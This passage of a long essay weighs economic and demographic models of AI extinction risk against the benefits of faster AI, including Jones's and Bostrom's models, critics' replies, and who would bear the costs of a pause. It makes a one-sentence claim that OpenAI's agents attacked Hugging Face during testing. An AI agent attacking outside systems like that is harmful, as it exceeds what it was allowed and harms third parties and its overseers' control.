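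Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble when people adopt AI, and it gives the highest risk they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the results if AI brings 10% growth, if it brings infinite consumption at once, and if it brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
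|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. The logarithmic curve has no limit, so infinite wealth would justify almost any risk, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

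The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, and the evidence on γ is mixed. An online reworking, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. In Jones's formula, that gives an acceptable risk of about 10% if AI only speeds up growth, which is close to Hubinger's estimate of the actual risk. Lashkari infers a much lower γ, between 0.3 and 0.8, from how the value of a statistical life rises with income. At 0.8, 10% growth that lasts forever has infinite value in the formula, which implies that people should accept any risk short of certain death. Estimates based on ordinary differences in income probably can't show how much risk people would accept to become 55 times as rich.

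### If AI also saves lives

The last column of the table is much less sensitive to γ because longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer. Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk of extinction. He discounts the future by 2% a year, made up of a 1% base rate and a 1% chance of dying. If AI cuts the chance of dying to 0.5%, the total falls to 1.5%, and a steady stream of well-being becomes worth a third more (2 divided by 1.5). People could then accept a 25% risk of losing everything and be no worse off on average. The gain from faster growth raises that to 26.5% or 29.0%.

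Caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers death rates. When γ is 2 and consumption is infinite, lowering the discount rate enough to put great weight on later generations reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would also live longer. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant while death rates fall. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

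These numbers would support opponents of a pause if the choice were between AI now and no AI ever, as it is in Jones's second model. But a pause only postpones the benefits, so the relevant comparison is between a risky AI now and a somewhat safer one later. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and that it carries a 10% risk of extinction. Jones would accept that risk, since it is well below 29%. Yet by his formula, waiting a year would be better still if it lowered the risk by more than about half a percentage point, to below roughly 9.5%. That is far less than the reduction Amodei hopes for from an extra year or two of safety work. However, the reduction must be net of any risk the pause adds, and the model doesn't include rivals who might keep developing AI during the pause.

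In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's first model and got less encouraging results. He assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% risk each year it runs, and that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only if the value of extra consumption fell slowly and either people discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Its effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. When the value of extra consumption falls quickly, people run the AI for only a few years, so there is less risk for a pause to remove. Houlden also tried to find the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

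### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find a far wider range. In one of their scenarios, AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75% a year to between 5% and 40%. With logarithmic utility, the risk society should tolerate runs from about 5.5% to 91%, depending on the growth rate and on how much people discount the future. With γ at 2, it falls to between about one in a million and one in 100,000. On those figures, even the aviation standard that Price suggested would look only moderately strict.

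Jones gets a tolerable risk of 4.9% with the same γ, so the curve alone can't explain Growiec and Prettner's much lower numbers. The two models also differ in how much a year of life is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like an annual income in dollars, with survival costing one dollar a year. At that level, extra consumption has almost no value, and with γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If I put Jones's six into their formula, with 10% growth and a 1% discount rate, the tolerable risk rises from 0.0006% to about 4%, close to Jones's 4.9%.

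Their logarithmic results don't have this problem, since they imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. One quite strange result among them is that, with the same growth and discount rates, society should be indifferent between never building advanced AI and building an AI that is certain to kill everyone after 145 years. This is because the well-being of people that far in the future is discounted so much that it counts for very little.

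Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of frontier AI companies, judging by their careers, may be less averse to risk than most people, and that competition may also make them feel forced to gamble. If so, the people making the decision would accept risks that the public would refuse.

### Learning before adopting

Jones calculates acceptable risks by assuming that people decide once, with the information they have. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman drop that assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology would speed up growth across many industries but might cause a disaster, and people learn more about the danger over time. One of their results, as Jones summarizes it, is that delaying adoption can be best if the damage is irreversible. An industry that depends on the technology may be unable to stop using it once people learn it is dangerous,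 which is a reason to keep some industries from adopting it at first.

In their model, the best approach is to adopt the technology gradually at first and typically faster later on. They also find that slower adoption can be better for a faster-improving technology when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

This is the option value from the example of the project worth 3 or −3, applied to a whole economy. It supports keeping AI out of power grids and weapons for longer than out of bookkeeping. It gives less support to a halt in training, because a company can train a model before many people adopt it. If the danger comes from the model's behavior inside the company, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

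### Effectiveness that nobody has measured

The least certain number in the 2025 model is how much risk each dollar spent removes. Jones prints his 0.01 with a question mark, and Lashkari adds two more question marks. No experiment or historical record shows that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk from AI, or that half of the risk is removable.

Jones responds by varying the numbers. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value in between equally likely. This is more honest than a single guess, but the range is still an assumption. Someone who thinks that safety research probably fails would draw most values from near zero, and the best amount to spend would then be nothing in many more simulations. The average of 8.1% therefore depends on Jones's choice of ranges as well as on the economics.

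This uncertainty is at least easier to reduce than some of the others. A government could spend $1 billion on safety research, see what that achieved, and then decide whether to spend the next $10 billion. A long pause would give it fewer chances to adjust.

### A value of life stretched to extinction

The $10 million figure is based on small risks to individuals. In a 2025 comment titled *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier asks whether people would pay at the same rate to prevent extinction, and she looks to US spending on asteroid defense for an answer. She estimates that ten years of planetary defense, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path, cost about $3 billion and lowered the risk to Americans by 12 in a million. Dividing the cost by the expected lives saved gives about $750,000 per life. Jones's model uses $7.5 million at a ten-year horizon,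 which is lower than $10 million because an average American would have fewer years left when the danger came.

With a value that low, Jones's test would put the best level of spending at zero in the baseline. But Chevalier's figure shows what governments have done, which may not be what they should do. She suggests that voters may want more protection but be bad at judging whether their government provides enough. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should leave asteroids alone. Her calculation also assumes that the program halved the risk, and she concedes that some adjustments would raise the value per life.

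Countries may also spend too little because they hope others will pay. Stopping an asteroid protects everyone on Earth, but most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defense, and Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI. If rich countries restrain AI development, poorer ones with more to gain from fast growth may take more risk, which would cancel part of the benefit.

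The value could also be too low, because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, and many would consider extinction worse. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the case for spending more doesn't depend on counting future generations. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher spending on preventing catastrophes, and they object that an argument from future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

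### Choosing the starting probability

Jones does not base his 1% on a particular calculation. He describes it as conservative because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers produced median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari doubts that such surveys are a sound basis for policy. People are often overconfident and sensitive to how a question is worded, and some critics complain that the survey's designers approached the subject from the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

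Jones's 1% risk is a fifth of the lower survey median, so it allows for considerable exaggeration in the survey, and in his published results even 0.5% supports large spending. That defense is weaker once the cost covers all ten years, because the best level of spending is then zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at 5%. People who disagree about the survey would therefore disagree about whether to spend anything.

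When probabilities are unreliable, one option is to plan for the worst plausible one, which Lashkari mentions as a possible extension. This would raise spending if the size of the risk were the only unknown. But the effectiveness of spending is also unknown, and in the worst plausible case the money achieves nothing, so planning for that case could just as well mean not spending it.

A higher probability of extinction can even make a precaution less valuable, because surviving AI gains humanity only a short future if other catastrophes are likely to follow. *High risk, low reward* makes this argument against people who believe both that humanity faces great danger and that reducing it has astronomical value. The argument matters most for estimates that count many future generations. Jones's baseline counts only the remaining decades of people now alive, so other dangers would have to be severe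 to affect it much.

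## Models that count the lives lost by waiting

Jones weighs lives against consumption, so his answers depend on how many dollars a year of life is worth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves money out and measures both the risks and the benefits in years of life. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases and stop people from aging. About 170,000 people die every day, so a delay would mean that more people die before any cures arrive.

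Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but the disease may kill them first. Unlike a household without a smoke detector, which will probably be fine, a patient who does nothing will die.

The paper counts only people alive now, and only the length and quality of their lives. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work.

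### Launching now or never

Bostrom considers a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that medicine with superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average.

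If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

If success brought 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 66.7%.

Even the lowest of these limits is about three times Hubinger's estimate of the risk. But the rule only identifies when a launch raises the average, and a small chance of an enormously long life can raise the average a lot. Like Jones's second model, the rule leaves out the option of launching later.

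### Choosing the date

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Before the launch, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and after a successful launch a 1-in-1,400 chance. The risk of catastrophe starts at p, and safety work reduces it by a constant proportion each year, so that a launch after t years carries a risk of P = p × e^(−rt). Expected remaining life is then

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P) × 1,400.

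The first part is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to launch:

r × P = (1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk that a year of safety work would remove is larger than the loss from waiting. That loss is the chance that someone dies during the year and would have been saved by launching, minus a small amount for the year that people live while they wait.

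Bostrom's results for four starting risks are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
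| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

The longest waits are in the middle rows, because both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, safety work that removes 1% of the risk each year lowers it by only half a percentage point in the first year. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have saved, so waiting isn't worthwhile even at the start. At 10% a year, the first year removes five points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk is about 19%, when another year would remove only about two. At 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year and 1% after 20 months, which soon leaves little to gain from waiting longer.

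### Discounting and risk aversion

If people care less about the distant future, the acceptable risk in the model is much lower and the best delay is longer. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in today's terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, so launching now beats never launching only if the risk is below about 44%, less than half the limit without discounting. The best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and from zero to 29 years for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year.

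The best delay is shorter if life improves after the launch, because waiting also postpones the improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the best delay for the 20% risk is again zero. If the improvement is large enough, even discounting favors an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life soon.

Bostrom then allows for people who value an extra year less when they already expect many. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With this adjustment, the delay for the 20% risk becomes 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still 17.9%.

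The adjustment is mild. Its coefficient, taken from studies of how patients value length of life, is 0.26, while Jones used 2 on the same scale for consumption. Applied to undiscounted years, 0.26 implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying now and having about 102 years left. I suspect most people would refuse, and a model based on their refusal would recommend longer delays.

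### Moving fast, then pausing

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they had released it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work. Progress would soon slow as the easy discoveries ran out.

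In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, the length of the first two periods combined. The best pause shortens to a few months if the initial risk is 5% and lengthens to more than six years if it is 80%.

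If the system is five years away and safety improves by only 5% a year until then, people now alive would do best to build it immediately and then pause, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% risk, the pause would last 1.3 years, and the system would launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

This is almost the reverse of Gan's case for pausing early, which assumed that merely having a very capable model adds risk every month. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a company can safely study a finished system for a year before launching it. That seems optimistic, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist. If the ordinary death rate doubles at that point, the best pause for a 20% risk falls from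 1.3 years to under seven months. But a shorter pause helps only if the launch ends the danger. If the danger comes from the system itself, it may be better to build it later.

The paper also gives a partial answer on how to end a pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years. The imagined tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but using them still gives a slightly better expected result than any fixed launch date.

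Bostrom warns that a real pause could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and a temporary halt could become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its own lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

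### A death rate that is too high

The appendix to Bostrom's paper sets the death rate before the launch at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That is more than three times the world's actual rate of about 0.76% a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, in a population of 8.2 billion.

This happens because the model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 more years of life. Real deaths come mostly in old age, so relatively few people now alive will die next year and many will die several decades from now. The model gets the average right but puts too many deaths in the first few years, which are the years that matter for a short pause.

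To see the effect on a one-year delay, suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk. Expected life is then 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 years. If everyone waits, they gain about one year before the launch, but some of them die during it. The delay breaks even if the risk has fallen to a level P at which

1 + (1 − death rate) × (1 − P) × 1,400 = 1,260.

At a death rate of 2.5%, P is 7.8%, so the year of waiting must remove 2.2 percentage points of risk. At 0.76%, P is 9.4%, and the year must remove only 0.6 points. The same calculation for other starting risks gives:

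| Risk if launched today | Break-even risk reduction, Bostrom's death rate | Break-even risk reduction, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

These figures are this reference's own arithmetic, not Bostrom's. They fall as the risk rises because a launch that is more likely to fail can be expected to save fewer of the people who would die waiting.

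The correction reverses some of the model's results. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a twentieth of it each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. Launching at once is then better under Bostrom's death rate, but waiting is better under the actual rate. For a 10% risk, the corrected threshold is close to the half a percentage point that Jones's formula gave in a similar case.

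The correction matters less for longer delays because, as people now alive age, their death rate will rise toward Bostrom's figure and eventually pass it. The actual death rate therefore supports a pause of a year or two much more strongly than one of several decades.

### Barnett's test

Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, counted deaths in an online debate and reached a conclusion similar to Bostrom's. He started with a 2% risk of catastrophe and assumed, generously in his view, that a ten-year pause would halve it. At 68 million deaths a year, about 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of those now alive. If AI could have saved them, the pause would expose a typical person to an 8.3% chance of death to avoid a 1% chance. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would raise that person's overall risk, since about 1.6% of people would die during it.

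The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends largely on the assumed 2% risk. Even eliminating a 2% risk would save fewer lives in expectation than are lost in three years at the current death rate. If the risk is 10%, halving it removes five percentage points, equivalent to more than six years of deaths.

One critic of Barnett's argument thought that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could cut the risk by half or more, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. If the risk started at 10%, halving it would remove five percentage points, which narrowly passes Barnett's own test because about 4% of people would die in five years. Another participant expected a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI to provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause and to improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. An opponent who put the total risk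 at not much above 10% found that hard to believe, but accepted that a one-year pause would need to remove only about 0.7 points to be worthwhile, and thought this plausible.

The two sides agree fairly closely on how many lives a year's delay would lose, but disagree about what the delay would achieve. Their estimates of its benefit are guesses, and these differ by far more than the correction to Bostrom's death rate.

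They also disagree about how ordinary people would make the trade. Barnett suspects that most would accept nearly 1% of extra risk to have the benefits a year earlier. His critic thought 0.1% was closer, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age, and another participant suggested 0.01%. As evidence, Barnett cited heavy spending on health care, very little spending on preventing extinction, and falling birth rates. The critic answered that societies spend even less on research into aging. I think neither side's evidence is good, because voters have never had to decide whether to accept a stated risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for aging.

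### When future people count

Bostrom's earlier work is famous for the opposite conclusion. In a 2003 paper, he considered everyone who might ever live if humanity spread to other stars. His cautious estimate assumed ten billion people around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies. Even on that estimate, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

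Bostrom argued that this is a reason for caution rather than for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay.

In the 2026 model, with the corrected death rate and a 10% starting risk, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about a year and a half of delay. Whether future people count changes the answer by a factor of several million, far more than any dispute about discount rates or safety progress could. The papers don't contradict each other, however. The earlier one already said that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of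 dying of old age first, and the later one calculates that balance.

Many people probably hold a view in between. One reader reran the 2026 model assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the original model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. With the 10% sacrifice, by my calculation, it is after about 22 years, when the risk is 16%. A fairly modest concern for future generations can therefore more than double the best delay, though it doesn't come close to justifying a delay of millions of years.

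### What people want, and whether anyone asked them

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), is dismayed that an early advocate of reducing the risk of extinction would publish such an analysis. He accepts that benefits belong in the calculation, but objects that the analysis ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and measures well-being instead of what people want. He expects that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

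Häggström also points out that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk their own operation, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says he is only exploring one moral view, but this does not reassure Häggström, because readers may accept the conclusion and forget that it depends on that view.

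Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complex view, and that it helps to examine the parts separately. People want their children to live well, which favors waiting, but they also want their parents to live, which favors speed. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than everyone who might live over future eons. As for consent, the patient still makes the final decision, and an analysis of the odds can inform that decision without settling who should make it.

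These replies are a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but they don't show that its results should guide policy, and Bostrom doesn't claim they do. One commenter observed that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. We would presumably think they were wrong to take that risk.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

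Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple rule would then treat two offers as equal. The first is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The second is the certain death of 97% of people, after which the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second offer monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. The critic concluded that nobody should accept the first offer either.

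Bostrom replied that the rule only identifies when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also thought killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would be a reason against the second offer.

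The critic answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem with smaller numbers, because the best time to launch in them often comes while the risk is still 20% or 30%. I think this is the better argument, because Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress would help if the danger came from a natural process, but here somebody has to decide to launch a system that may kill everyone.

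### Is delaying a cure like causing a death?

The same distinction affects how to count the people who die during a pause. In one exchange, an advocate of faster AI said that anyone who blocked a cure for his cancer would have harmed him, whatever they called it. His opponent replied that patients sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an agency that refuses a grant.

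The advocate thought the difference was force, and that a law stopping AI companies from working is less like a scientist retiring than like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The opponent was not convinced that force was the difference, because a surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. The opponent also thought that forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the patients whom a later discovery might have helped.

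They agreed that the deaths matter but disagreed about whether people who support a pause are to blame for them, and so whether the pause needs a stronger justification than other policies. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, deaths in an AI catastrophe also count for more, since somebody would have caused them. Anthropic resembles the scientist who works more slowly when it delays its own model, while a government that bans a rival from continuing is closer to the person with the gun, though patients have no obvious claim to a treatment that nobody has invented.

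### Does slower AI mean slower medicine?

Bostrom and Barnett both count everyone who dies during a delay as someone AI would have saved. That would be true only if a year's pause postponed every cure by a full year.

The effect may be smaller for several reasons. A pause in training more capable models would leave researchers with the existing ones, and governments could exempt systems built for biology. Trials, factories and hospitals also take time, and a smarter model can't eliminate all of it. If laboratories would have needed that time to catch up with AI's ideas anyway, a year's pause might delay cures by only six months, which would cut the break-even risk reduction by about half, from 0.6 points to 0.3. These reasons don't apply if a cure for aging requires a superintelligence.

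Bostrom acknowledges that medicine could improve without superintelligence, and that this would justify waiting longer. He imagines that people become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten years. In his formal version of this scenario, the ordinary death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as developers have a capable system. The best pause for a 50% risk then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. The best pause for a 20% risk stays at 1.3 years at the usual discount rate, partly because safety work has slowed by then.

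A commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the main alternative to superintelligence for people who want to live longer. The criticism is fair, because the paper works out the best delay with and without the breakthrough, but someone choosing today needs to weigh the two cases. Other commenters asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Bostrom agreed in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that medical research on aging has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he sees as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

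### Deaths from lost income

A pause could also cause deaths without delaying any cures. If it made people poorer, they would spend less on medical care, safer cars and better housing, and some would die earlier. James Broughel and Kip Viscusi estimated in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021) that roughly one extra death occurs in the United States for every $109 million of lost income. They derived this from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, and the share of each extra dollar that people spend on reducing their risk of death, about a tenth.

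Suppose that AI would raise growth to 4.5% a year and that a one-year pause leaves consumption 2.5% lower than it would have been. For 340 million Americans who each consume $56,000 a year, the loss is about $470 billion a year, which implies around 4,300 extra deaths a year, or only 0.0013% of the population. By delaying cures for everyone, the pause could directly cause hundreds of times as many deaths during the year of delay.

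Adding these deaths to the lost income as a separate cost would count them twice, because the $470 billion already includes them. At $10 million each, they come to $43 billion, roughly the tenth of the lost income that people would have spent on protecting themselves. The estimate is also specific to the United States. In a country where people can't yet afford clean water or basic medicines, a much smaller loss of income could cause a death.

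## Who would pay, and what people say they would give up

A household that buys a smoke detector pays for its own safety. The losses from a slowdown in AI would fall much less evenly. Some shareholders could lose large sums on paper and some patients could die, while many other people might notice nothing for years.

### Shareholders and pension savers

Share prices would probably fall first. American households held $67.77 trillion of shares at the end of 2025, a record third of their wealth, and the richest 10% owned about 87% of those shares, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest 1% own more than half, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

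If all these shares fell by 27.8%, as the S&P 500 immediately does in the private investor's model of a two-year pause, households would lose about $18.8 trillion. If the richest tenth bore 87% of that loss, they would lose an average of $1.2 million per household, and everyone else would lose about $21,000.

Most families would lose much less than $21,000, because even among families outside the top tenth, a minority holds most of the shares. In 2022, 58% of families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but the typical holding in the bottom half was $12,600 (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). The same fall would reduce that holding by about $3,500. Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*).

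But figures on the concentration of stock ownership can make ordinary savers look safer than they are. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, gives the top tenth's share as 88%, excluding retirement accounts, where many middle-income families keep most of their stocks. People with a guaranteed pension would be protected at first, but their employers, or taxpayers for public pensions, would have to cover the shortfall.

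People who save through index funds are invested in AI even if they never chose to be. JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that 30 companies linked to AI made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, so a fund that tracks the index would have about that share of its money in them.

The loss would also depend on age. Stock market gains have made families headed by someone aged 75 or older the wealthiest in America, while the youngest families have become poorer over the past three years, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Retirees who live on their savings may have to sell after a crash. A 25-year-old who puts money into a pension every month would buy at lower prices, and might end up better off if the market recovered.

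### Companies, builders and chipmakers

AI companies have promised to spend money that they expect future models to earn. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If a pause stopped OpenAI's revenue from growing, its shareholders could lose no more than they had invested. The cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders counting on its payments would bear the rest of the loss.

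The effect on construction workers depends on what the pause forbids. A pause that stopped training but still let companies build data centers to serve customers would threaten fewer jobs than a limit on the total number of chips. Electricians could find other work more easily than chip engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gets more than half its revenue from the category that includes AI chips. Its workers would lose a lot because of a decision that the US and Chinese governments had made.

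### The old, the sick and the poor

A patient can lose much more than a shareholder if superintelligence is delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the best launch date differs from person to person. Other things being equal, he thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if an early launch goes wrong.

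The earlier arithmetic for a one-year delay shows how far apart these interests are. If launching today carries a 10% risk and success brings 1,400 years of life, the delay must remove this much risk to be worthwhile for each person:

| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| American aged about 30 | 0.15% | 0.06 points |
| Average person worldwide | 0.76% | 0.6 points |
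| American aged about 80 | 5% | 4.7 points |
| Someone seriously ill | 10% | 9.9 points |

A person with much more than a 10% chance of dying within the year should oppose the delay even if it made the launch perfectly safe. The 30-year-old should accept the delay for a benefit nearly eighty times smaller than the 80-year-old would need.

Bostrom adds that many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off, and that this favors an earlier launch. He argues that this holds for the poor even though poor countries have young populations with decades left to live, because life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap narrows when one compares the years that people now alive have left, but it doesn't disappear.

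The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. Someone who believes that about 70 years make a full life would reach the opposite conclusion, that the launch should come later, because the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly when people are ill and lonely, problems that superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

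That study shows that old people value their lives, but it fits less well with his claim about the sick. Patients who won't give up five weeks of life for excellent health don't seem eager to risk their lives for a better quality of life. A much longer life might still tempt them, and that is the main thing a launch would offer the very old.

A bigger assumption is that the benefits would reach these people soon. Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share them, although he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. The history of HIV treatment suggests that the benefits could reach poor countries late. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving them, roughly 2% of those who needed treatment. If a cure took ten years to reach a poor country, a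 pause would make no difference to a patient there who was going to die this year. The pause would harm people who are healthier now and would fall ill about when the cure was due.

Poor countries can also gain a good deal from models that already exist. In a 2024 randomized trial in Nigeria, secondary school students who used GPT-4 as a tutor after school for six weeks improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a gain that the World Bank's researchers compared to nearly two years of ordinary schooling. Students elsewhere could get the same help during a halt to frontier training, if their schools had computers and electricity.

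Bostrom's calculation assumes, too, that people consider only themselves, though he thinks that concern for younger and older relatives might roughly cancel out.

### A halt that most people might not notice

In one online discussion about pausing AI research as soon as possible, a supporter argued that stopping it would disrupt almost nobody's life in any concrete way. Covid lockdowns provoked a backlash because they closed schools and kept families apart, but a pause in research would be an abstract political question, and people would exaggerate both its benefits and its harms.

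This seems right about daily life, apart from pension statements, since people could still use the chatbots they had the day before. But a pause could be easy to live with and still mean giving up a great deal. As with the deaths from German coal smoke, nobody would know which patients a delayed model would have saved, so voters would have little reason to end the pause.

### People who might gain

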